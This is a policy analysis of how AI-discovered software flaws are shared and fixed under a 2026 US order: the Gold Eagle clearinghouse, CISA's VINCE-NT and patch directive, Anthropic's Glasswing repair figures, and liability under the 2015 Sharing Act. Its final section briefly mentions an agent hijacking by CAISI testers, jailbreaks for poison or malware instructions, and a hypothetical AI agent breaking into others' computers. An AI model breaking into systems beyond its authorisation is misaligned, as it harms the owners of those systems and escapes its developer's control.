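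There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. Publication also seems to have stopped before the new reporting line was set up, so the reporting line probably didn't cause the halt. The more realistic danger is that officials will release only the results they like, which they can do even when CAISI chooses its tests in advance, as it did for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Requiring CAISI to publish at least a summary of every completed evaluation by a fixed date would prevent this, and secret details could stay in an annex.

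## How the Gold Eagle clearinghouse handles software flaws found by AI

A government test can show how well an AI model finds software flaws, but someone still has to deal with the flaws that banks, security companies and independent researchers find with it. Section 2(d) of the June 2026 order assigns part of that job to a clearinghouse, which the administration launched on July 14 as Gold Eagle.

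### Many scanners, one inbox

Anyone with a capable model can scan open-source software for flaws because its code is public. The results go to the software's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. When Gold Eagle launched, maintainers were complaining of a flood of AI-generated reports, some of them startlingly accurate, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Accurate reports can take more work than bad ones because maintainers can't discard them. Even a duplicate takes time to read and match with the first report.

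Repeat reports build up quickly when several companies scan the same program. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and five companies each independently find 60 of them. The maintainers receive 300 reports. The chance that all five companies miss a particular flaw is 0.4^5, or about 1%, so the reports cover about 99 different flaws and the other 201 are repeats. If each company had scanned a different program with 100 flaws, the same effort would have found 300 different flaws. Companies using the same model would probably find many of the same flaws, so their reports would cover even fewer different ones.

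Some repeated scanning is useful because one company alone would have missed 40 of the flaws. But companies have to know about each other's scans to judge where a second scan is worthwhile. The order calls this "deconflicting" the scans. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that deconflicting works only for "the people inside the tent". Outside researchers will keep scanning whatever they like and writing directly to maintainers. She thought the government had a better chance of stopping its own agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

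### The July launch and CISA's August description

In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) promised a system to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". It claimed that Gold Eagle had already begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that on a press call that day, a senior official described a team of industry and government engineers who would rank and fix confirmed flaws. The hunt for flaws would include closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Officials were still building a way to tell the people who needed to know about flaws without leaks.

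Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "a wartime footing". Stanciuc (2026), in *Gold Eagle*, found that the launch featured much of this kind of language but little explanation of how the system works.

CISA's fact sheet of August 14 defined Gold Eagle as "a software capability" for taking in AI-enabled reports, validating them and removing duplicates. ExecutiveGov reports that the software does the first sorting for CISA's existing disclosure programme, and that CISA wants it to supplement rather than replace private efforts. Wiley's client alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) lists another function, getting validated information to software makers, operators and agencies faster.

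CISA's August definition of the clearinghouse leaves out two things promised in July, coordinated scanning and a team of engineers to fix flaws. Even if a software maker receives a report sooner, it still has to write the fix. The Stack's *Gold Eagle* described the clearinghouse as apparently "CISA with some extra bits", and the August definition largely supports that description.

### One report, from the bank to the hospital

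Suppose a bank uses an AI model to scan an open-source library for opening compressed files. The model finds a flaw that lets an attacker use a specially made file to take over the computer, and the bank's engineers confirm that the attack works.

The bank can report the flaw through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), which predates Gold Eagle. VINCE is a website where the finder of a flaw, the software's maker and a coordinator can exchange messages privately. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, launched it in 2020 with CISA's sponsorship. On CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, the bank would enter the product and version, describe the flaw, and explain what an attacker would need to exploit it and what they would gain. It could attach one file of up to 10 megabytes. The form suits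 a researcher reporting one flaw, but a company whose model has found two thousand needs a way to send them in bulk. CISA presents Gold Eagle as the channel for reporting on that scale.

Early accounts differ on who could use the new channel. Cybersecurity Dive reported in July that anyone could report flaws to the programme through VINCE, while *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a note by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, described Gold Eagle as not yet available to the public. Both could be right if the public had the old form and only selected companies could send reports in bulk. In August, CISA told people with conventional reports to keep using VINCE.

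The bank's report may never reach the clearinghouse. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, expects most people to go to the software's maker first and to use the clearinghouse for flaws that need national coordination. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Sharing Act) protects companies that share threat information, but the bank's lawyers may hesitate to send the report if they aren't sure the law covers it.

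If the report does arrive, software checks whether the flaw is real. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that automation and AI would analyse and rank reports before passing them to CERT/CC. The software could pass on a false report and waste the maintainers' time, or reject a real one, in which case the flaw may go unrepaired while the bank believes it has done its part. Lorenc thinks the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated", because organisations have become much better at sorting real flaws from nonsense since they started using Mythos and similar models. The bank's working attack should make its report easy to confirm.

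The next step is to check for duplicates. *Insights into the CVD Process* (Bean, 2026) explains that analysts at Idaho National Laboratory, who support CISA's disclosure work, already search old cases and the public catalogue of known flaws to make sure a finding is new. Gold Eagle should catch many duplicates before they reach the analysts. But two reports can describe the same flaw in different words, or different flaws that cause the same crash. The crash caused by the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw depended on two mistakes. One company's model might report the missing check on the start of the range, and another's might report the write to an invalid address. Repairing either mistake would stop that crash, but if Gold Eagle discarded one report as a duplicate, the mistake it described could stay in the code and become dangerous again after a later change.

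The software also can't detect duplicates of reports sent directly to the maintainers. If another bank has already reported a flaw that way, the maintainers will get a second report of it even if Gold Eagle works perfectly.

A report that meets CISA's requirements opens a case in VINCE. People do much of the work after that, and there may not be enough of them. Moussouris said in August that CERT/CC didn't have the funding for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports could wait for weeks or months. In a hypothetical case where 100 qualifying reports arrive each week and the analysts can handle 60, 400 reports would be waiting after ten weeks. A new report would then wait nearly seven weeks if the analysts took them in order.

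CISA has since taken over the platform. On September 17, 2026, it launched VINCE-NT ("New Technology"), which it hosts and manages, according to SC Media's *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2026). CERT/CC kept its old portal open but announced that after November 17, all reports to CISA must go through VINCE-NT. If the bank used the old portal after that date, it would reach CERT/CC but couldn't expect CISA to act. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026) lists better sorting tools and more detailed case statistics among the improvements. These may shorten the queue, but Moussouris's worry about staffing now applies to CISA's own team. Neither article mentions Gold Eagle, so it is unclear how the two systems connect.

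Analysts also have to decide how urgent the case is. The government can help because it knows, as most companies don't, which industries criminals and foreign states are trying to break into. A flaw in the compression library is urgent if hospitals use it to open files from strangers, but much less so if only an old game contains it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt argues that defenders need to see how the models rank severity, and that people who understand what a system does still have to decide what to fix first. The National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) infers from the Treasury's public statements that the early emphasis may be on financial institutions. That would help the bank, but an equally serious flaw in a water utility's control software might have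 to wait.

An analyst then connects the bank with the library's maintainers and helps them correspond. In July, CISA and four allied agencies advised software suppliers to acknowledge a report within two or three business days and to keep such reports out of ordinary customer support, where staff may overlook them. A volunteer maintainer may have no support desk and no time to reply that quickly. If the maintainers don't respond, or won't agree to a reasonable schedule, CISA may publish the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact them, with or without a patch, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. The threat of publication can push a slow company to act, but if the maintainers are overworked volunteers, publication may only leave their users exposed. Anthropic gives maintainers up to 135 days, so they could receive two reports of the same flaw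 with very different deadlines.

The maintainers write the repair or accept someone else's. Cybersecurity Dive suggests that specialists working with the clearinghouse could help them understand the flaw. The specialists could also publicise patches that users have written for old versions the maintainers no longer support. The engineers in the White House official's account would also write repairs. But the maintainers control the official version of their library and would be wise to check a stranger's patch carefully, since a bad one can break other programs or add a new flaw.

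Finally, CISA publishes an advisory so that operators know what to install. Hospitals may not know that their scanners and record systems contain the library, and the makers of those products have to release updates too. In *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, CNN's Hadas Gold describes a 2021 flaw in open-source software that left hundreds of millions of devices open to attack. CISA tries to give affected users time to protect themselves before it publishes, which is hard with open-source software because the fix is usually public.

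CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, its best-known list of urgent flaws, wouldn't help the hospital at this stage. To qualify, a flaw needs a catalogue number, an effective remedy and credible evidence that attackers have used it, as SC Media's *You can now nominate vulnerabilities for CISA’s KEV with this form* (2026) explains. A flaw that only the bank's engineers have exploited doesn't meet the last requirement. The hospital therefore depends on an ordinary advisory, or on whatever private channel officials have built since July. If it can't install the patch, it also needs to know how else to reduce the risk, for instance by blocking compressed files from outside. Lorenc considers giving such practical advice a really important role for the government.

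### Who runs it and who takes part

The Record described Gold Eagle as housed in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. The administration didn't specify at the launch which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, Wiley's lawyers described it as jointly managed by the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. CISA handles the resulting cases, so it probably does the largest share of the daily work.

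The Treasury's role has some logic, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. Moussouris replies that disclosure depends on trust, which researchers and software makers have built with CERT/CC over decades. They also have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither the mission nor the relationships. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, points out that Congress gave CISA the job of warning people about flaws. He would restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships with industry instead of creating a new body. CISA's takeover of VINCE partly addresses both complaints, although the order still makes the Treasury responsible for the clearinghouse.

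The White House declined to name the companies taking part, mentioning only "open-source software partners" and American critical infrastructure companies. Anthropic has said it would participate and has committed to giving federal officials its threat-intelligence reports in advance. Without a list of members, the maintainers of a library can't tell whether the companies that scan it most are coordinating. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that small operators such as local governments could gain most from shared findings, because they often can't look for flaws themselves. They can benefit without contributing, but only if larger organisations with good models contribute a lot.

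### The public catalogues

Gold Eagle deals mainly with flaws that are still secret. Once a flaw becomes public, it gets an entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) system, the catalogue that analysts search for duplicates. Each entry has a unique number that software makers, scanning tools and hospitals can all use to identify the flaw. Many organisations can issue these numbers, including CISA, which assigns them to flaws that people report to it and acts as the issuer of last resort. NIST's National Vulnerability Database then adds information such as a severity score and the affected products.

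If Gold Eagle succeeds, these catalogues will have more work. In August, NIST asked for ideas on modernising its database. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the CVE system, because they think AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional ways of managing flaws. A delay in cataloguing could cancel out much of the time saved earlier. In the example, the maintainers might repair the library within a week, but a hospital that relies on an automatic scanner might not learn that it needs the patch until the catalogue entry is complete.

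CISA has tried to make its own notices easier for software to process. The status information in VINCE-NT, which shows whether a product has a given flaw, follows the format of CVE records more closely than the old system's did.

### Competing clearinghouses

Private groups were building similar systems before Gold Eagle launched. The Linux Foundation created Akrites, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and others, to help open-source projects find and handle flaws. It was due to launch in September. Chainguard set up Athena with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase. IBM and Red Hat have a third project, Lightwell. California announced its own programme on August 10, covering state systems and critical infrastructure.

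Stamos sees no need for the government to step in, because he thinks the private sector is doing a great job. Noah Ringler, a former AI policy lead at the Department of Homeland Security, also questions the need for a separate clearinghouse and suggests putting more resources into the existing ones. CISA responds that Gold Eagle supplements this work, and argues that VINCE alone can't handle the growing number of flaws found with AI.

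With several clearinghouses, maintainers could still get duplicate reports, which clearinghouses exist to prevent. If a bank reports the compression flaw to Athena, a cloud company reports it to Akrites and a power company reports it to Gold Eagle, each clearinghouse sees only one report, but the maintainers get three. The clearinghouses could avoid this by comparing their open cases, but each would have to trust the others with secret flaws. Exchanging cryptographic hashes like those Anthropic publishes wouldn't be enough, because two reports of the same flaw in different words have different hashes. Lorenc expects the coordinators to agree on "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". One simple shared rule would be for every clearinghouse to first ask the maintainers whether they know about a flaw, but this would add to the maintainers' mail.

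The government's best argument for its own clearinghouse is that it can add intelligence about attackers and reach organisations outside the private alliances. It can do both without receiving every report.

### A target for thieves

A database of unpatched flaws is valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. Moussouris asked why they would break into more than a thousand open-source projects and software companies when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Software makers already keep lists of their own unpatched flaws, but a thief has to steal each list separately. A central database may also contain working demonstrations of how to exploit the flaws, so the thief wouldn't have to write an attack.

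CISA's recent record gives this objection some weight. In May 2026, the agency learned that keys to its cloud systems were in a public code repository. Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026) reports that Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the security company GitGuardian, had sent nine notification emails and got no answer. The warning reached CISA through a reporter. The agency admitted that its reporting channels were poorly defined, and it took longer than expected to replace the keys. Help Net Security reports no theft of information about flaws from VINCE. But CISA now hosts that information itself, so a successful attack on its systems could expose much more than it would have before September.

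Valadon praised CISA for publishing an account of its mistakes, which most organisations would have hidden. The agency says VINCE-NT has built-in tools to protect sensitive data. SC Media asked for details of the security improvements but got no answer before publication.

Some finders may also worry that the government's own hackers will use the flaws they report, because the Department of War, which includes the NSA, helps run Gold Eagle. Agencies have a process for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret for their own use, but CISA's rules exempt reports made through its disclosure programme. Those rules predate Gold Eagle, so officials should confirm that the exemption also covers a report that enters through the clearinghouse and never becomes a case.

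### No power to make anyone repair anything

Gold Eagle coordinates repairs, but it can't order a company to make them. A software company that disagrees with the ranking of its flaw can leave the flaw unrepaired, and a utility can ignore the advisory. CISA can set repair deadlines for civilian federal agencies under its separate powers.

Several practitioners told Infosecurity Magazine that the government was concentrating on the wrong problem. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs said that even before AI arrived, every security team he had worked with had more repairs than it could finish. He argued that ranking flaws better doesn't provide the engineers or the maintenance time to install fixes. Justin Beals of the compliance company Strike Graph said that successful programmes make somebody responsible for each repair and then measure the results. In his view, the launch announcement described only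 the first half of such a programme.

Officials have answered parts of this criticism. The team of engineers described in July would add some repair capacity, if it exists on a useful scale. In August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", acknowledging that organisations can't repair everything. If a team has a hundred reports and time for only ten repairs, a better-ordered list helps, provided the ten at the top are the right ones. Removing duplicates also frees up some of the maintainers' time, even without more engineers.

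Moussouris advised the administration to choose a limited set of software. She also urged it to record a baseline now, because without one nobody could tell whether the clearinghouse had helped. The number of reports received would be a poor measure, since it will rise as models improve even if Gold Eagle does nothing useful. A better measure would be how long it takes, after a finder first reports a flaw, for the maintainers to receive a confirmed, non-duplicate report, compared with the same interval before July 2026.

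## Whether shared flaws get fixed

A confirmed report in a maintainer's inbox protects nobody until someone writes a patch and the people who run the software install it. The defensive half of the June 2026 order assumes that finding and sharing more flaws will make systems safer. Four measures help to test that:

- the share of reports that are real, meaning that the flaw exists and an attacker could use it
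- time to patch, from the day the maintainers receive a report to the day they release a fix
- time to installation, from that release to the day an operator has the fix running
- time to exploitation, from the day a flaw becomes public to the first attack that uses it (a negative number if attackers knew about it first)

If attackers start using a flaw two days after it becomes public, and a hospital takes 43 days to install the patch, the hospital is exposed for 41 days.

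Finding a flaw can therefore do harm at first if nobody else would have found it, because the patch shows attackers where to look. This objection is weaker now that many people have models that find the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched by the time Anthropic reported them. Someone else had evidently found at least some of those flaws, and the next person to find them could have been a criminal.

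### An invented month

The figures in this example are invented. Maintainers of a group of open-source projects receive 1,000 reports each month. Of these, 300 are duplicates, and 420 of the remaining 700 describe real flaws. The maintainers can repair 200 a month, so the backlog grows by 220 a month and reaches 1,320 after six months. Even if the reports then stopped, clearing the backlog would take more than six months.

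Faster triage (checking and sorting reports) would get the 420 real flaws to the maintainers sooner, but it would add few repairs. If a clearinghouse removed all 580 useless reports, and each would have taken the maintainers half an hour, they would gain 290 hours. At ten hours per repair, they could repair 229 flaws a month instead of 200, and the backlog would still grow by 191 a month. To stop it growing, they would need to repair more than twice as many flaws as they do now.

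Ranking the flaws correctly by severity also leaves the backlog the same size, but if 60 of the 420 flaws are severe and the maintainers repair those first, no severe flaw has to wait until the next month.

### Project Glasswing's results

Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. These are the totals for November 2, 2026.

| Stage | Findings |
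|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. The first delay comes before maintainers are involved, because six outside firms have reviewed only about a sixth of the candidate flaws. Of the reports, 1,862 went through that review, so up to about 4,100 confirmed findings may still be unreported. Anthropic acknowledges that it has many such findings and blames limited capacity. It sent the other 3,225 reports directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. Those reports may include false alarms.

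The firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, including flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Anthropic also gives priority to findings that look severe, so the rate may not hold for the 31,590 candidates that the firms haven't reviewed. Garrity mentions that Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data transfer tool curl, received five findings from Mythos, only one of which turned out to be a security flaw. One project is a very small sample, but curl's developers know their code better than a contractor does.

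Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Of the flaws that both rated, Claude labeled 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity. The contractors who checked ratings for Anthropic in April agreed with Claude's ratings much more often. Maintainers may give lower ratings because they know which parts of the code an attacker can reach, but they may also play down flaws in their own work.

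Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, but he based his counts on Anthropic's public records. He found that the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had complained earlier that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that something about the data looked "fishy".

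By May 22, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%. In its update that day, Anthropic said the number was low because most maintainers were still early in their 90-day disclosure window, some had released patches without an announcement, and many were overloaded. The first explanation no longer applies to those early reports, but it does apply to many newer ones. When Garrity checked, about five months into the project, maintainers had received roughly 2,500 reports. By November that number had doubled, while the dashboard's count of patches had risen by only half.

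Companies that repair their own software have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool used a publicly available model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These organisations have paid engineers and don't have to persuade outsiders to fix the flaws. Glasswing's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, by Anthropic's count, but the company has given no total for repairs. The poor repair rate on the dashboard therefore covers only open-source software.

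### How much maintainers can take

The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month. By August 2026 it was getting about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the Linux kernel's private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Different researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws.

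Maintainers face a different kind of overload than they did at the start of the year. In January, Stenberg stopped paying rewards for reports about curl because so many were worthless. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says that since the spring, maintainers have struggled more with the number of genuine findings. Removing bad reports and duplicates would have solved much of January's problem, but people have to write fixes for genuine findings.

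Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. The company reported in May that high- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average may make patching look faster than it is, because it leaves out flaws that hadn't yet been patched, which were the majority.

Private companies have promised a lot of extra labour. IBM and Red Hat described Project Lightwell as a $5 billion effort with 20,000 engineers, and Chainguard committed $50 million and 100 engineers, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). Chainguard also wants to be a maintainer of last resort for projects that nobody maintains. If even a small part of this work goes into writing patches that maintainers accept, it would reduce the backlog more than another sorting system would. So far these are announcements, and a count of accepted patches would be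 better evidence.

### Patches that arrive after the attackers

Most operators are slow to install patches even when they know attackers are using a flaw. CyberScoop reports that Verizon's annual data breach report, which CISA cites, found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair was 43 days, up from the 32 days given in GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026).

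The patching workload is also growing. The public CVE catalogue gained more than 67,000 flaws by mid-September 2026, and ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026) cites a forecast of 96,000 for the year. Cian Heasley, a consultant at Acumen Cyber, told ITPro that better catalogue records won't make "anyone's patching backlog smaller".

Attackers can try to exploit a flaw within minutes of its announcement. On October 21, 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by up to 70% of websites, released patches for two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a web server. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit them in the hours before the announcement. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive as counting tens of thousands of attempts in the next 45 minutes,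 hundreds of thousands within two hours, and eventually millions.

Two days after the patch, however, the security company CrowdStrike had seen probing and failed attacks but no successful ones, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. A working attack had to suit the target's version of PHP and its other software, which gave defenders a little time. Counting attempts as exploitation therefore understates the time before the first real damage.

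In other cases, attackers exploit a flaw before defenders know it exists. Gunnar Hellekson of Red Hat told TechTarget in the spring that, by some measures, they do so seven days before. That is an executive's summary, and such measures usually cover flaws that attackers chose to use, a small share of all flaws. But the attacks on Ivanti's remote-access equipment that came to light in October fit this pattern. Intruders had combined three unknown flaws to enter organisations' networks and steal login details. A faster patch could not have prevented the first victims' losses. The best hope against such zero-days is that a defender's AI model finds them before attackers do.

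### Binding Operational Directive 26-04

On June 10, 2026, CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Deadlines had previously averaged two to three weeks, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The order, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), doesn't apply to national security systems or to certain systems run by the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It applies to contractors only through their contracts. However, FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, will require its providers to follow matching rules by December 7, 2026.

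Agencies set the deadline for each flaw by answering four questions:

- Can strangers reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV)?
- Can attackers reliably automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attack give them total control, or only partial control?

The answers can combine in 16 ways. The table below groups the combinations set out in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

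| Deadline | Flaws it applies to |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for intruders | In KEV and gives total control, on an exposed machine or with an automatable attack (or both) |
| 3 days | Exposed and automatable, and either in KEV or gives total control, but not both |
| 14 days | Any other flaw in KEV; or exposed and either automatable or giving total control |
| 60 days | Outside KEV, and either exposed with none of the other factors or automatable on an unexposed machine |
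| Next major upgrade | Outside KEV, not exposed and not automatable |

CyberScoop and some lawyers illustrate the three-day deadline with a flaw that meets all four criteria, but any three are enough.

The deadline for fixing a flaw can change. If a flaw in a public web server gives attackers total control but is hard to exploit automatically, the agency has 14 days to fix it. If CISA adds the flaw to KEV, the agency has three days and must also look for intruders. If the agency then takes the server off the internet, the deadline goes back to 14 days, which is a sensible way to get more time when it can't patch quickly.

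A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so staff also check for signs of a break-in. CISA's guidance has them save the machine's memory before they patch, because a restart can destroy that evidence. They should finish a report within 72 hours of the flaw's addition to KEV, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

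Agencies can meet short deadlines only if few flaws have them. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1% of flaws had a three-day deadline and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, hopes that agencies will spend the time they save on the urgent cases. That agency may not be typical, though, and Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalogue, is "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline.

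Agencies may also lack the information they need to answer the four questions. In its directive, CISA promises ratings for automation and control for every catalogued flaw, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found such ratings for only 45.8%. His company sells the missing ratings. CISA's rating service is only a few years old, so many of the gaps may be in old entries, but a neglected server is likely to have old flaws. The law firm Wiley, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, adds that the guidance doesn't cover flaws with no patch or flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them.

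CISA deliberately left out another danger, attackers who are already inside a network, because they often rely on stolen passwords and badly chosen settings. The directive concentrates on machines that face the internet. Inside the network, CISA recommends other measures, such as dividing it into separate parts and requiring login methods that resist phishing, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”* (2026).

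CISA was already using the new deadlines in the autumn. It added the PHP flaws to KEV on October 26 and gave agencies until October 29, eight days after the patch. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) reports that CISA added two of the Ivanti flaws on October 30, with deadlines of November 2 and November 13. The system rates each flaw separately, although the attackers had used these two together. That may still work, since fixing one flaw can stop an attack that depends on both.

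Nobody outside the government can tell how many agencies met these dates. The full set of deadlines applies only from December 7, 2026, 180 days after the directive, so there can't yet be a full year of results. According to SecurityWeek, the previous directive made agencies report their progress but didn't penalise those that missed a deadline. So "binding" means that officials have a legal duty to comply, even though agencies aren't fined for missing a deadline.

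### Rural hospitals and community banks

The directive set no deadline for a rural hospital running the same PHP software. AFCEA reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local partners and operators of critical infrastructure to adopt its approach. The June 2026 order directs CISA to help these groups get security tools, but doesn't require them to use the tools or fix any flaws.

Insurers may apply some pressure. Rosanes (2026), in *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise*, suggests that they may use the federal deadlines as a benchmark even though the directive doesn't bind them. That could push a community bank to patch faster, but a hospital could also lose its cover for missing a deadline that some federal agencies can't meet either. Wiley calls the timelines "bordering on unrealistic" and warns that people may mistake them for a schedule for every organisation.

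A hospital usually has more trouble acting on warnings than getting them. CISA's advice on PHP was to find every copy, patch it, and take offline any system that couldn't be patched. A scanning tool could help a hospital find copies hidden in the products it uses. The hospital would still need suppliers that release updates quickly and staff with time to install them, and it may not be able to take the system offline while it waits.

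Basic precautions may therefore help small operators more than access to a frontier model would. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and detailed logs, partly because these don't depend on any one patch arriving in time. Tyler Fordham of the security company Dark Wolf argues in TechTarget's *Industry reacts to Gold Eagle vulnerability management plan* that Gold Eagle should support and fund defenders rather than just tell them what to fix. The order doesn't set aside new money for this support.

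It is also unclear what help CISA will offer. On October 26 it released a four-year strategy that gives it 60 days to review its current services and 180 days, until late April 2027, to publish a plan for carrying it out. There is no public count of the rural hospitals, community banks or local utilities that have received tools because of the June 2026 order, or of the flaws they have fixed with those tools.

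### What the government can take credit for

Most of the counted repairs came from private work that started before the order. Mozilla's 271 fixes and the 10,000 findings by Glasswing's partners date from before June 2, and IBM and Red Hat announced Lightwell on May 28. Without the order, Anthropic would still have sent reports to maintainers, who would have had about the same capacity to handle them. Gold Eagle's reporting software opened only in August, and officials haven't said how many repairs it has led to.

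The directive is the clearest government contribution, because it changed what agencies have to do. But CISA already had the power to issue it and had discussed the time limits with some agencies beforehand. CISA had probably started work before the order, because it issued the directive so soon afterward. Britain and India have issued similar guidance. Federal agencies would also have had deadlines without the directive, because KEV deadlines have existed since 2021 and CISA sometimes set them at a week or even a day. The order may have sped up the change and given it more weight within the government, but it probably wasn't the only cause.

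Early access for trusted partners might also have led to repairs. OpenAI's 13-day preview of GPT-5.6 was slightly shorter than the two weeks maintainers needed on average to fix a serious flaw, and less than a third of the median time organisations took to fully repair a flaw known to have been exploited. A preview that short could help a company that finds flaws, writes patches and installs updates for its own product, but it would help a hospital that depends on a long chain of suppliers much less. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published what the partners repaired in that time.

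To measure the effect of sharing, officials would need to record the date of each step for individual flaws, from the first report to installation of the patch. They could then compare flaws that went through Gold Eagle with equally severe flaws that didn't. Comparing overall averages would mislead, because a clearinghouse that picks the most urgent flaws would look fast even if it made no difference. Anthropic's dashboard records some of the early dates, but none after the patch. Nobody publishes matching figures on installation, or on how many AI-discovered flaws attackers later used. Without those figures, the public can see that known flaws are increasing much faster than repairs, but not whether break-ins have become rarer.

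## The law and secrecy rules that decide what is shared

Suppose the bank that found the flaw in the compression library wants to report it. Its lawyers will first consider who could use the report against the bank. Customers could sue, arguing that the bank knew its systems were unsafe. A regulator could ask how long it had been running the faulty library. If the bank compares notes with its rivals, someone could accuse them of collusion. A journalist or an attacker could request the report under a public-records law. The bank could also lose legal protection for trade secrets or its lawyers' advice by sharing them with outsiders.

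An AI developer has a further worry if its own agent has broken into someone else's computers, because its report is partly a confession.

The 2015 Sharing Act deals with most of these fears. It requires no company to report anything, but it protects those that do so voluntarily. (Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015", which invites confusion with the agency.)

### What information the Act covers

The protections apply to "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat to a computer system, such as a security vulnerability, a way of exploiting one, or the harm from an incident. A defensive measure, such as a patch, detects, prevents or reduces a threat.

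The Act defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control. This definition easily covers software flaws.

It is less clear whether the Act covers model weaknesses, because it defines a security control as something that protects an information system or the data in it. The attack that let CAISI's specialists hijack ChatGPT Agent defeated such a control. But a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison defeats a filter that protects people, so the Act may not cover a report about it. A jailbreak for writing malware falls between these two cases. The Act's definition of a threat also excludes actions that only violate a consumer product's terms of service, and some jailbreaks may do only that.

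An AI agent's break-in produces many indicators, including the addresses it used, the flaws it exploited and the data it copied. The definitions do not require the attacker to be human. But investigators will also want to know why the agent did it, and the answer may be in training records or staff messages, which may go beyond what is "necessary" to describe the threat.

### The protections one by one

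The law firm Perkins Coie lists most of the protections in *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025). The table applies them to the three kinds of information, based on the Act's definitions. No court has settled the doubtful cases for AI models.

| Protection | Software flaw | Model weakness | AI agent's break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits over sharing | Covered | Covered if it endangers a computer system, otherwise doubtful | Covers the report, but not the damage the agent did |
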